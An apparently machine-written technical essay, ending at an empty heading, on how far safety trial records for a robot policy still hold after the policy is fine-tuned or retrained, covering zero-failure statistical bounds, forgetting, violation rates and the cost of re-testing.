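# Reusing safety trial evidence when a robot policy is retrained

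## What a trial record shows, and why retraining puts it in doubt

A robot policy is the learned model that turns a robot's observations and instructions into actions. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which developers build by taking a model pretrained on images and text and training it further to output robot movements. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), the policy usually receives camera images, a written or spoken instruction and the current state of the robot's joints, and returns a short chunk of future actions.

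Before a robot works near people, its developer normally runs safety trials and counts the failures. The resulting record covers only the version of the policy that was tested. Developers usually update the policy later, and after each update someone has to decide how much of the old record still supports a safety claim about the new version.

### How policies change after their trials

The largest change is full retraining, in which the developer trains a new model from an earlier starting point, often with a new architecture and new data. NVIDIA's GR00T line of humanoid policies went through four such releases. Kadam and Parsa recount that NVIDIA replaced the vision-language backbone, doubled the action module to 32 layers, later cut it back to 16, and added 20,000 hours of human video to the pretraining data.

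Fine-tuning is more limited than full retraining. The developer starts from the existing weights and continues training on new demonstrations, usually for a particular robot or task. A low-rank adapter takes even less computation, because the original weights stay frozen and training adjusts only a small set of numbers that the model adds to them. In reinforcement learning from deployment, the policy learns from the robot's own attempts, with more emphasis on actions that turned out well. Compression involves no new data. Quantisation, for instance, stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model fits on smaller hardware, which slightly changes the actions it computes. An assessor cannot tell from the kind of update how much the behaviour has changed, because a small adapter can teach a robot a new way of reaching and a full retraining can reproduce much of the old behaviour.

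Developers update policies often because working robots produce training data. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes up to 96 robots that send their attempts to a shared training process and receive the updated policy while they keep working. Robots may run different versions at the same time. This training raised the success rate on a phone-packaging task from 79.2% to 98.3%, and few developers would give up a gain that large to keep an old trial record valid.

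### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a policy, version A, has completed 3,000 trials with no harmful contact. The developer must show with 95% confidence that the harmful-contact rate is below 1 in 1,000 trials. The developer then fine-tunes version A on new demonstrations to produce version B, which will do the same work in the same places. What may the developer claim about version B?

The answer depends on what the 3,000 trials showed about version A. A trial is one complete attempt at a task, however many control steps it takes, scored for whether a safety failure occurred. The failure probability, p, is the chance that a randomly drawn trial ends in a safety failure. Reliability engineers call this the probability of failure on demand. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) defines it for a program as the chance of an incorrect output on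 an input selected at random from the distribution of inputs.

For a robot, that distribution is the operating conditions, meaning the mix of tasks, objects, people and settings in which it will work. The developer draws the trials from this mix. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) includes lighting, table texture and object positions in it. So p applies to a policy under particular operating conditions, and can change if either the policy or the conditions change.

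If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n trials all pass is (1 − p)^n. The zero-failure bound is the value of p at which a clean run of that length would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

Setting p to 0.001 and solving for n gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or 2,994.2. The developer needs 2,995 clean trials, which Ladkin and Littlewood round to 3,000 in their table. Version A's record meets the requirement with five extra trials and gives a bound of 0.000998.

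Raising the confidence level to 99% increases the number of clean trials needed for the same claim to 4,603. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) reports that engineers put the computer-based protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence. A single failure also weakens the claim that a trial record can support. One harmful contact in version A's 3,000 trials would have raised its 95% bound to about 1.6 in 1,000.

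The bound is an upper limit, and a clean record gives little information about how far below it the true rate lies. A policy that causes harmful contact once in 10,000 trials would complete 3,000 trials without incident about 74% of the time, and a policy that never causes it would always do so.

### Two meanings of 95% confidence

The calculation above is frequentist. It treats p as a fixed unknown number, and the 95% describes the test procedure. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, a run of 2,995 trials would have no failures at most 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that version A is safe enough.

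A Bayesian calculation does give such a probability. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which expresses how plausible each value of p is before the trials, and updates it on the results to get a posterior. "95% confidence" then means that the posterior gives a 95% probability that p is below 1 in 1,000. The two meanings are easy to confuse. Ladkin and Littlewood explain 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the condition holds, which is the Bayesian meaning.

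The slide does little harm under a uniform prior, a common choice that treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Current robotics papers such as *Memory Without Curation* (2026) use it to report success rates. Under this prior, the probability that p is below a limit b after n clean trials is 1 − (1 − b)^(n+1). The developer then needs 2,994 clean trials for the 1-in-1,000 claim, one fewer than before.

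A different prior can change the answer a great deal. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) calculated how many miles without a death would show, at 95% confidence, that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The frequentist method required 275 million miles. An assessor who was already 90% sure that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers needed 69 million, and one who was only 10% sure needed 476 million, even though both calculations used the most pessimistic prior consistent with the assessor's belief.

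A Bayesian assessor can use version A's trials to inform the prior for version B, and then argue about how much weight they deserve. The simple frequentist bound has no prior, so an assessor must either count a version A trial in n as if it were a trial of version B or leave it out.

### What the bound assumes

Bishop and Povyakalo list the assumptions that IEC 61508, the international standard for functional safety, attaches to this kind of test. The test cases must follow the same distribution as real use, the runs must be independent with respect to the cause of failure, and an adequate mechanism must detect any failure that occurs. An unstated assumption is that the system stays the same. Ladkin and Littlewood make this explicit by requiring the likelihood of failure to be constant over time.

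Representative trials are hard to arrange. Kadam and Parsa report on a simulated benchmark in which two well-known VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, scored above 90% on the standard scenes and 0% once the testers moved the objects slightly. A long record without failures in one arrangement of a kitchen may therefore be very weak evidence of how a policy will perform in the same kitchen after someone moves things around.

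Trials aren't independent when they share a setup, an operator or a long continuous session. Suppose version A's 3,000 trials came from 300 setups with ten attempts in each, and that all ten attempts in a setup always turned out alike. The developer would have only 300 independent results and a bound of about 1 in 100. Real correlations are weaker than this, but treating the trials as independent still makes the bound too low.

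Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, worked out what happens when an assessor suspects that test outcomes are correlated. In their examples, the assessor gave a 5% probability to outcomes that cluster together. In the worst case consistent with that belief, confidence in the system rose with each clean test, peaked, and then fell towards zero. Confidence can fall because tests that are too easy, or a detector that misses failures, could also explain an extremely long clean run.

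In robotics, there is reason to doubt that trial scoring catches every harmful contact. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a learned judge scoring trials from video cannot detect excessive force that leaves no visible trace, or help that an operator gives off camera. If version A's scoring caught only four in five harmful contacts, its clean record would support an upper limit on the harmful contact rate of about 1.25 in 1,000, which would not meet the requirement.

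Identical weights do not guarantee that the system stays the same across trials. Many VLAs start from random noise when they generate an action, but p stays constant as long as each trial uses fresh noise. Memory that lasts from one trial to the next can change p. *VLRLA* (2026) presents a method by which a policy improves during deployment from its own history of actions and rewards while its weights stay fixed. Later trials of such a robot therefore test different behaviour from earlier ones.

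### What an update breaks

Fine-tuning breaks the assumption of one fixed system, even when the tasks, test sites and scoring are unchanged. If p_A and p_B are the per-trial failure probabilities of versions A and B, the probability of version A's clean record over 3000 trials is (1 − p_A)^3000, which does not depend on p_B. The record alone is therefore compatible with any value of p_B, and inferring anything about version B from it requires a further claim linking p_A and p_B.

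The textbook chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* argues that a small update to conventional software does not necessarily have a small effect. It says a clean operating history counts only if the software was exactly the same throughout ("no updated versions!"), because software has many points where a slight change in circumstances produces quite different behaviour.

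A neural network has fewer explicit branches than a conventional program, so the argument applies only in part. But physical contact also creates a sharp threshold. A gripper that passes one centimetre from a hand has the same clean record as one that passes two centimetres away, but a shift of one centimetre towards the hand would bring the closer gripper into harmful contact.

A high average success rate doesn't show that a policy is safe either. Suppose version A completes its task in 95% of trials and causes harmful contact in 1 of 10,000, while version B also completes 95% but causes harmful contact in 1 of 200. Version B's rate of harmful contact is fifty times version A's and five times the limit. In an evaluation of 200 trials, the success rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so even if every harmful contact also made the task fail, the extra half a percentage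 point of failures would be too small to distinguish from noise. There is also a 37% chance that version B would cause no harmful contact in those 200 trials.

Training can produce such a shift unintentionally. Fine-tuning adjusts the policy's weights to reduce the average error on the demonstrations supplied. If none of them shows a person reaching across the table, nothing in the training objective preserves the robot's response to that event, even though the same weights help to produce it. Learning from outcomes has a related weakness. The method in *Learning from Fleet Experience* gives each attempt a single label, success or failure, and takes its training actions from the successful ones. An attempt in which the robot brushed someone's arm and then finished the job becomes an example to imitate, unless the definition of success excludes such contact.

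The evaluation in that work used 120 trials per task, a large number for the field. Even if none of those trials had involved harmful contact, the zero-failure bound would still have been about 2.5%, some 25 times the limit set for version B. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes the general point that "successful adaptation is not evidence that safety survived the update."

### What version B might inherit

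The developer could count the whole record and claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 for version B with no new trials. This requires a reason to think that version B is at least as safe as version A. The most promising reason is that safety comes mainly from a part the update did not touch. Zhao and colleagues consider a car whose simple, separately verified safety system keeps the accident rate constant while the learned driving software changes. They accept this only as a first approximation, because new driving software presents the safety system with different emergencies. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes updates that respect a component's agreed interface, which may need only local checks, from updates that move the boundary, which may invalidate several claims at once. The developer cannot use this argument for version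 B if the policy itself decides how close the gripper comes to a hand.

At the other extreme, none of the record counts. This is the established practice for nuclear protection software. As Bishop and Povyakalo describe it, engineers who find a failure correct the software and test it again from scratch. Version B would need another 2,995 clean trials, and so would the next update.

Partial carryover is an option between these, in which some of version A's trials count towards the claim for version B under a stated argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) allows for this with claims that compare a new version with its predecessor, supported by regression tests and incident trends. The argument has to include how p_B is related to p_A, and it should be falsifiable.

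In the example, version A had only five more trials than it needed, so discounting its trials by more than about 0.2% means version B needs some new testing. If the argument justified counting half of the old trials, version B would need 1,495 clean trials of its own. Whether half is too much or too little credit depends on how much retraining changes a robot's behaviour, especially in rare situations.

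## What retraining does to a robot's behaviour

Version B is version A fine-tuned on new demonstrations, but that description omits most of what determines how version B will behave. Developers who start from the same model and the same demonstrations can produce robots with very different success rates. An assessor therefore needs to know more about how version A was retrained before judging how much of its trial evidence to reuse for version B.

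### What to record about an update

The account should be complete enough for another engineer to repeat the update.

| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Data | Demonstrations added, removed or trimmed; wording of the instructions; any old demonstrations mixed in |
| Starting weights | The exact saved model from which training began |
| Seed | The number that fixed the random choices made during training |
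| Method | Supervised or reinforcement learning, which weights could change, learning rate, number of steps |
| Action interface | The scale that converts outputs into joint movements; how many actions the robot carries out before the policy computes new ones |
| Hardware and site | Arm, gripper, cameras, lighting, onboard computer and its numerical precision |

Small edits to the training data can determine whether a robot moves at all. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy to make a low-cost arm put a green ball in a basket. The demonstrations began with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds long, before the operator moved the arm. One of the policies was Diffusion Policy, which generates a sequence of actions by gradually removing noise. Trained on these recordings, it failed to start moving in 106 of 110 trials. After Cowling cut out the pauses and retrained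 it, it failed to start in only 15 of 150. The two sets of trials took place on different days, but Cowling also retrained a control model on the untrimmed recordings and tested it alongside the trimmed models, and it still failed to start in 9 of 10 trials. A motionless arm makes no harmful contact, so the untrimmed version would have had an excellent safety record, but that record would not have shown whether the trimmed version was safe.

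The training method can matter just as much. Cowling fine-tuned π0.5, a large pretrained VLA, in two ways, using the same demonstrations, number of steps and learning rate. With a low-rank adapter that trained 0.07% of the weights, the robot succeeded in 4 of 110 trials. When Cowling trained the whole action expert, the part of the model that computes movements, the robot succeeded in 130 of 200. In a small pilot, raising the adapter's learning rate tenfold increased successes from 0 in 10 trials to 5 in 10. An assessor who knows only that the developer used an adapter can't tell which of these outcomes to expect.

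The action interface is easy to overlook because it sits outside the learned weights. A policy usually outputs numbers on a standard scale, and software converts them into joint movements using the range of movement in the training data. Suppose the old demonstrations moved a joint through 40 degrees and the new ones move it through 60. If the developer recalculates the range, an output that used to command a 10-degree movement now commands a 15-degree one. Keeping the scale fixed gave the best results when a robot learned several tasks in turn, as Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*

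A robot can also make movements that nobody demonstrated when it switches from one chunk of actions to the next. *TAVIS* (Spigler, 2026) measured this in simulated humanoid robots that turn their heads to look for objects. Human operators made about three head movements per episode, of 34 to 37 degrees each. The trained policies made 12 to 14 movements of about 12 degrees, and between 37% and 72% of these began at the same point in the eight-step chunk. This difference was not visible in the success rate. A developer who changes the chunk length between versions could therefore change how the robot moves near a person without changing any weights.

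Test conditions can produce a difference that looks like an effect of retraining. Cowling ran the same untrimmed Diffusion Policy models in bright and dim light, and they started in 16 of 50 bright trials and 2 of 50 dim ones. Light made little difference to SmolVLA, a smaller VLA, which started in 36 of 50 bright trials and 32 of 50 dim ones. If version A were tested in the morning and version B in the evening, some policies would appear to have changed because of the lighting alone.

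### Retraining with a different seed

Retraining on identical data can also change a robot's behaviour, because training involves random choices, such as the order in which the model sees examples. A number called a seed determines these choices. Spigler compared π0 policies that used a movable head camera with π0 policies that used a fixed one, on a task where the robot had to wait for a light to turn green before grasping an object. The movable-camera policy succeeded in 65.6% of 96 episodes and the fixed-camera policy in 88.5%, a gap of 22.9 percentage points. Spigler then retrained both policies twice with new seeds. The movable-camera policy was ahead by 3.1 points in the second run and by 36.5 in the third, so the original gap was specific to one training run.

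For an assessor, the scores of a single policy matter more than the gap between two. The fixed-camera policy scored 88.5%, 89.6% and 51.0% in its three runs. Chance in the testing does not explain the third score, because its 95% interval, 41.2% to 60.8%, is well below the other two. Averages over all five tasks were steadier. The head camera came out ahead in every run, and the median time by which the robot's gaze led its grasp stayed between 2.50 and 2.65 seconds. A developer who checks only the average over many tasks could miss a large loss on one of them.

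Test results can also differ when the policy hasn't changed. To measure this, Cowling tested some saved models a second time on the same ten placements of the ball. Across 12 pairs of tests, the two scores differed by an average of 2 successes in 10, and 40 of the 120 placements gave a different result the second time. Independent trials with the same average success rates would have produced about 44 changes. A success on one placement was therefore weak evidence that the same policy would succeed there again.

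A seed's effect is detectable only when scores from different seeds differ by more than this repeat-test noise. Cowling found no such effect for π0.5, but four SmolVLA models trained on the same 50 demonstrations scored 3, 9, 3 and 6 out of 10. With 200 demonstrations, the arm failed to start in 8, 7, 4 or 0 of 10 trials, depending on the seed. One Diffusion Policy seed scored 6 out of 10, while another scored 0 in both its first test and a repeat. The π0.5 result doesn't rule out a seed effect, because ten trials leave an uncertainty of about 25 percentage points either way. Spigler's larger samples show big differences between runs of the closely related π0.

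The trial record therefore applies only to one set of weights. If the developer loses the file for version B and runs the same training again, the result is a third version with its own failure probability. A single before-and-after comparison also can't show what effect the new demonstrations had. To find out, the developer would have to fine-tune version A several times with different seeds and check whether the test results all shift in the same direction, by more than they vary between repeat tests of one model.

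### How much a policy forgets

Forgetting is the loss of old skills as a model learns new ones. Zhu and colleagues taught π0.5 five one-arm tasks in sequence on real robots, using 500 demonstrations of each and updating every weight. After the fifth task, the robot scored 20 out of 100 for stacking bowls and 0 for hanging a cup, compared with 100 and 97.5 for models trained on each of those tasks alone. Scores on the four earlier tasks fell by an average of 81 points from when the robot learned each task to the end of the sequence. In a second sequence, of five two-arm tasks, the average drop was 68.6 points.

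Two other papers seem to contradict this. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, on one simulated task after another and saw almost no forgetting. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports similar results for π0 and GR00T N1.5, also in simulation. Most of the disagreement disappears when the results are grouped by training method.

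| Policy and setting | Training method | Old demonstrations mixed in? | Average points lost on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, real one-arm tasks | Supervised | No | 81.0 |
| π0, simulation | Supervised | No | 69.6 |
| GR00T N1.5, simulation | Supervised | No | 75.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, simulation | Supervised | No | 78.7 |
| π0.5, real one-arm tasks | Supervised | Yes | −1.5 (a gain) |
| π0, simulation | Supervised | Yes | −0.7 (a gain) |
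| GR00T N1.5, simulation | Supervised | Yes | 0.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, simulation | Reinforcement learning, adapter | No | 0.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, simulation | Reinforcement learning, all weights | No | 40.9 |

The three groups calculate the loss in slightly different ways, and Zhu and colleagues give partial credit for each completed step of a task, so small differences between rows mean little. The large differences are consistent, and in all three studies supervised training on new tasks alone destroyed most of the old skill. In these figures, forgetting without old data was about as severe in simulation as on real arms, although Zhu and colleagues argue, perhaps rightly, that simulation understates forgetting because simulated tasks resemble one another and may have appeared in a model's pretraining data. They also trained with a single seed, which makes their individual scores uncertain but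 can hardly explain losses of this size.

Replay, which mixes stored demonstrations of old tasks into the new training, nearly eliminated forgetting in both studies that used it. Hu and colleagues avoided severe forgetting without replay by using reinforcement learning and a low-rank adapter, which limited how the weights could change. Reinforcement learning mostly shifts probability among actions the policy already takes, whereas supervised training raises the probability of the demonstrated action, however unlikely it was before. Severe forgetting returned when they removed either the reinforcement learning or the adapter.

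Pretraining helps most when the developer replays little old data. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* reports that, with about 2% of the old data replayed, pretrained models lost 10 to 20 points, while small policies trained from scratch lost 40 to 50. A few further training steps on an old task could often restore the lost skill. That is useful to a developer, but an assessor has to judge the weights that will go into the robot.

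In the example, the developer made version B by supervised fine-tuning, which caused the most forgetting in these experiments. The robot's work stays the same, so new demonstrations that cover all of it would keep the robot practised at its tasks. The robot could forget anything the demonstrations leave out unless the developer also replays old data.

Replay protects only behaviour that appears in the stored demonstrations. When Zhu and colleagues trained π0.5 on its fifth task, they kept 25 of the 500 demonstrations of each earlier task, chosen at random. If five of a task's 500 demonstrations had shown the arm stopping for a hand, there would be a 77% chance that none of the five was kept. The omission would not show up in the task scores unless someone put a hand in the way during testing.

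### Why violations can rise as skill improves

The forgetting studies measure how well a robot completes its tasks. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored safety separately in 200 simulated household tasks. Each task has its own rules, such as closing a jar before lifting it or not toppling nearby objects. A program checks the simulator's state against these rules at every step. The group fine-tuned several VLAs on 40 demonstrations of each task, keeping only demonstrations that completed the task without breaking a rule.

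Safe data did not reliably produce a lower violation rate. The share of trials with a violation fell from 22.3% to 17.5% for π0.5, but rose from 16.7% to 23.8% for π0 and from 16.8% to 37.3% for SmolVLA. The explanation lies in how often the robots did anything. Before fine-tuning, these were general-purpose models that almost never completed a task and often touched nothing. Peng and colleagues call a trial engaged once any part of the arm has touched an object relevant to the task. They count only violations that follow this first contact, so:

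violation rate = share of trials engaged × violation rate in engaged trials.

The table below applies this formula. Some of its entries follow by arithmetic from the rates that Peng and colleagues report.

| Policy | Trials engaged, before → after | Violations in engaged trials, before → after | Violations in all trials, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 41% → 84% | 54% → 21% | 22.3% → 17.5% |
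| π0 | 56% → 96% | 30% → 25% | 16.7% → 23.8% |
| SmolVLA | 33% → 89% | 51% → 42% | 16.8% → 37.3% |

After fine-tuning, all three policies broke a rule in a smaller share of the trials in which they touched something. But π0 and SmolVLA touched something in so many more trials that their overall rates of rule-breaking rose. If π0 had still touched something in only 56% of trials, its new rate of 25% in those trials would have given an overall rate of about 14%, lower than before fine-tuning. This assumes that the additional trials in which it touched something were no more dangerous than the rest.

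Unlike these starting models, version A presumably does its job already. If it engages in nearly every trial, fine-tuning cannot double its exposure to risk, but the developer should check how often it engages. Suppose version A stood still or missed its target in half of its 3,000 trials. Only 1,500 trials would then have tested the risk of harmful contact during work, and the bound on that risk would be about 2 in 1,000 engaged trials. If version B engaged every time, it might have twice the permitted risk even if its risk per engaged trial were no higher than version A's.

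Success rates don't reveal such differences. After fine-tuning, π0 completed 32.0% of trials and π0.5 completed 31.8%, but their violation rates differed by six percentage points. The share of successful trials that included a violation ranged from 6% to 21% across the fine-tuned policies. Peng and colleagues repeated the tests with three seeds for the policy's random choices during operation, but trained each model only once per group of tasks. Some of the six-point gap could therefore come from the training run, as in Spigler's camera comparison.

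The wording of instructions also mattered, but its effect depended on the task. Adding the safety rule in plain words to the instructions raised π0.5's share of engaged trials without a violation from 61.0% to 73.5% on the jar tasks, but lowered it from 69.7% to 61.5% on tasks with stacked objects.

These results come from simulation. The same group also compared simulation with a real arm in 12 matched settings, with 30 trials of each. Success rates agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.91, but the correlation for violation rates was only 0.09. The physical scenes matched the simulated ones only approximately, and a person scored the real trials while the program scored the simulated ones. Even so, a developer can't assume that a fall in simulated violations after an update will appear on the real robot.

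### Learned skills in hazardous situations

The rules in ManiGuard concern how a robot carries out a task, but fine-tuning can also make a robot better at tasks it should refuse. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of scenarios that require nearly the same movement, one harmless and one dangerous, such as placing a power bank on a tray and placing it on a cooktop. They fine-tuned four VLAs on only the harmless scenarios. As training continued in simulation, the policies completed more of the harmless tasks and also more of the dangerous ones.

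The group then tested π0 on a real arm after the same kind of fine-tuning, running 100 trials for each instruction and using harmless stand-ins, such as a soft mannequin in place of a baby. The robot completed 46.0% of the harmless tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. When the task was to hand something to the mannequin, the figures were 89% and 82%. The hardware trials show that the fine-tuned robot was dangerous, but Chen and colleagues did not test π0 on the arm before fine-tuning, so the evidence that training increased the danger comes only from simulation.

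When the group added examples of the robot backing away from dangerous instructions, the real arm's completion rate fell to 0.4% on dangerous tasks and stayed at 47.4% on harmless ones, so the problem was not inherent in fine-tuning. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in pairs where the harmless and dangerous versions looked or sounded almost alike.

A robot can therefore have a clean record partly because it lacks skill. Suppose 1 in 500 requests in the robot's operating conditions is dangerous, and completing a dangerous request causes harm. If version A completes 10% of these requests, they add 0.2 in 1,000 to its failure probability. If better training lets version B complete 40%, they add 0.8 in 1,000, which is most of what the requirement allows for all causes combined.

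Near misses in version A's record can help show whether retraining could cause new safety failures. In simulation, the fine-tuned π0 completed 33% of the dangerous tasks but reached the point just before completion in 61%. In many trials, a dropped object or a small misalignment may have been all that prevented the hazard. If version A's record contains such trials, an update that improves the robot's grip could turn these near misses into safety failures.

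### Failure rates far above the requirement

Most of the failure rates in these experiments are tens of per cent, while version B's must be below 0.1%. Even the best results fall far short of showing a rate that low. No policy broke a rule in the ManiGuard tasks that involved picking an object out of clutter, but with 55 tasks tested three times each, the upper limit on each policy's failure rate is about 1.8%. HazardArena's 0.4% figure comes from 2 completions of dangerous requests in 500 trials, which gives an upper limit of about 1.25%.

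An assessor has little basis for applying the relative change in one policy's violation rate to another policy that starts with a much lower rate. In ManiGuard, fine-tuning multiplied the overall violation rate by 0.8 for π0.5 and by 2.2 for SmolVLA, even though the demonstrations and rules were the same. Version A's bound of 0.998 in 1,000 leaves room for an increase of only 0.2%. There is also little reason to expect the same ratio at low rates. Many common violations come from clumsy handling of ordinary objects, which more demonstrations can correct, but a very rare harmful contact may depend on a situation that the demonstrations never show.

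Measuring the change directly would take far larger experiments. A developer would need about 18,500 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 failures in 1,000, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. Peng and colleagues ran 3,000 simulated trials per policy, and the physical experiments were much smaller. None of the groups began with a policy that had met a limit of 1 failure in 1,000, so nobody has yet measured how fine-tuning affects failures that rare.

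## Testing the new version from scratch

Nobody has measured how fine-tuning affects failures as rare as 1 in 1,000, so the cautious option is to set aside version A's record and test version B as if it were the robot's first policy. The developer then doesn't have to assume anything about what the update changed, but does have to run every trial again.

### The same-version rule and an objection to it

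*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) reports that IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions of use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) apply a similar rule to learned systems. In their template safety arguments for autonomous systems, tests support a reliability claim only if they all used the same version of the software.

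They give two reasons. Reliability does not always improve from one version to the next, so each new version needs some testing even when the trend is good. And for machine-learned parts, they think using data from earlier versions at all is "likely to be infeasible", because nobody can explain how the models work. An engineer who changes a conventional program can list the altered lines and argue that certain functions do not depend on them. Fine-tuning may change millions of weights slightly, and no one can tell from those changes which behaviour has stayed the same. Developers using the templates are still expected to rerun tests on a retrained model to check that it performs as well as the old one, but this does not make the old trials count towards the claim.

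Salako and colleagues suggest that the standard's rule is too "Draconian". They accept that after any change, the old trials are no longer a sample of the new system's behaviour. But they argue that the trials are only slightly less relevant, because small changes rarely cause a drastic loss of reliability. Working out how much relevance the trials have lost is hard. Ignoring the old trials is most wasteful when the required failure rate is so low that nobody can collect enough new evidence.

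Both sides can agree that version A's trials don't belong in the n of the zero-failure bound. They disagree about whether an assessor can defend some other link between the two versions. The claim that drastic losses are rare is more convincing for a repaired program or a replaced part than for a neural network. Fine-tuned policies have lost most of an old skill, and retraining with a new seed has cut a success rate from about 89% to 51%. But the developer may not need to explain the weights if there is good evidence about how differently the two versions behave. Salako and colleagues start instead from the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse.

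### What a full re-test costs

Suppose each trial takes five minutes, including resetting the scene. The table shows how much testing is needed to establish, with 95% confidence, that version B meets each of three limits on harmful contact.

| Required rate | Clean trials needed | Robot-hours | Nonstop running on 20 robots | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 | 12.5 hours | about 4,740 |
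| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2,500 | 5.2 days | about 47,400 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 25,000 | 52 days | about 474,400 |

At 1 in 1,000, a company with a fleet of test robots can follow the strict rule. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly say that sufficient testing of a complete system may be feasible where developers can automate it. That much testing would still be a big change from normal practice in robotics research. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that hardware constraints often limit an evaluation of a robot arm to between 10 and 60 trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on learned control of robot hands and found that only 70 said how many trials a reported rate was based on.

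Re-testing to support a limit of 1 in 100,000 would take 20 robots longer than a monthly release cycle. In 30 days of nonstop running, they would complete 172,800 trials, enough to support a limit of only about 1 in 58,000. Finishing within the month would take 35 robots. If people have to be present and the robots run for eight hours a day, 20 robots would need 156 working days. Until testing ends, the robots in service keep running version A, with any fault that version B was meant to fix. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that leaving a system alone can be riskier than updating it, for instance after someone discovers a critical flaw.

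These figures assume that version B passes without a failure, which is far from certain even for a good policy. A policy that causes harmful contact once in 2,000 trials on average, half the 1-in-1,000 limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without harmful contact.

After one failure, the developer might keep testing until the total reaches 4,742 trials, enough to show with 95% confidence that the policy meets the limit if there are no more failures. This adds about 146 robot-hours. But the calculation behind 4,742 assumes the developer chose that number in advance. If the developer plans to stop at 2,995 trials after a clean run and continue only after a failure, an unsafe policy gets two chances to pass. A policy that fails exactly 1 in 1,000 trials would then pass about 7.6% of the time, not 5%.

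A developer who sees a harmful contact will often want to correct the policy, but under the strict rule the correction resets the count to zero. Zhao and colleagues describe the same problem for self-driving cars, where a redesign after a fatal crash could make the earlier data obsolete. If every corrected policy still failed once in 2,000 trials, the developer would need about 6,900 trials on average to get a clean run, more than twice the number planned.

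The 275 million miles mentioned earlier for self-driving cars come from the same arithmetic. In a widely cited study, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far cars would have to drive without a death to show a death rate below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The answer is 3 divided by that rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover the distance. Zhao and colleagues recount that Google presented 1.4 million miles of road testing to the US Congress. Even with no deaths, those miles could only have supported an upper limit almost 200 times the human death rate.

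### Tests that stop early

Most evaluations fix the number of trials in advance. A sequential test lets the developer check the results after every trial and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Its stopping rules limit the risk of error despite the repeated checks.

Snyder and colleagues built such a test, called N-SCORE, for deciding whether one policy has a higher average score than another. It keeps a running total, X, which starts at 1. The developer runs one trial of each policy, scores both from 0 to 1, and updates the total:

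new X = X × (1 + ξ × (B's score − A's score)).

The method sets ξ, a number between 0 and 1, using only earlier results. If ξ is 0.5, a trial that version B passes and version A fails multiplies X by 1.5. The opposite result halves X, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If version B is no better than version A, X does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore stop as soon as X reaches 20 and conclude that version B has the higher average, with at most a 5% risk of a false conclusion.

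N-SCORE can also use partial-credit scores, which can shorten a comparison. A policy that completes 90% of a task and a policy that never moves both have a success rate of zero, but a graded score separates them quickly. Snyder and colleagues tested the method on existing data from more than 4,500 hardware trials and 2,000 simulated ones. It needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests, and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that record only success or failure. These are best cases, since two policies with similar averages take longer to separate under any method.

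Suppose the developer scores each trial 1 if there was no harmful contact and 0 if there was. If versions A and B both complete 3,000 clean trials, every pair is a tie and X is still exactly 1. The developer could not conclude from N-SCORE which version is safer, however many more clean trials both completed.

A sequential test of version B against the fixed limit can do better than this, but it can't approve version B any sooner than the zero-failure bound allows. A policy that fails 1 trial in 1,000 has a 13.5% chance of completing 2,000 trials without a failure, so a test that approved policies after 2,000 clean trials would approve this one far more than 5% of the time. For the same reason, no stopping rule can allow approval after a clean run shorter than 2,995 trials.

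Early stopping saves far more robot time when version B is unsafe. If version B causes harmful contact in 1 in 100 trials, the first case will come after about 100 trials on average. The developer would see it after a little over eight robot-hours and could cancel the remaining 240.

Partial credit, such as recording how close the gripper came to a person's hand, gives a useful number even in a clean trial, but it does not remove the need for many trials. N-SCORE compares averages, and a harmful contact belongs to the extreme end of the distribution. N-SCORE could correctly find that version B stays farther away on average, at 12 centimetres compared with version A's 10, even if version B hits a hand once in 200 trials. To estimate the rate of harmful contact from these distances, the developer would need a model of how often close approaches become collisions, and checking that model at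 a rate of 1 in 1,000 would again require a great many trials.

### Choosing among several candidates

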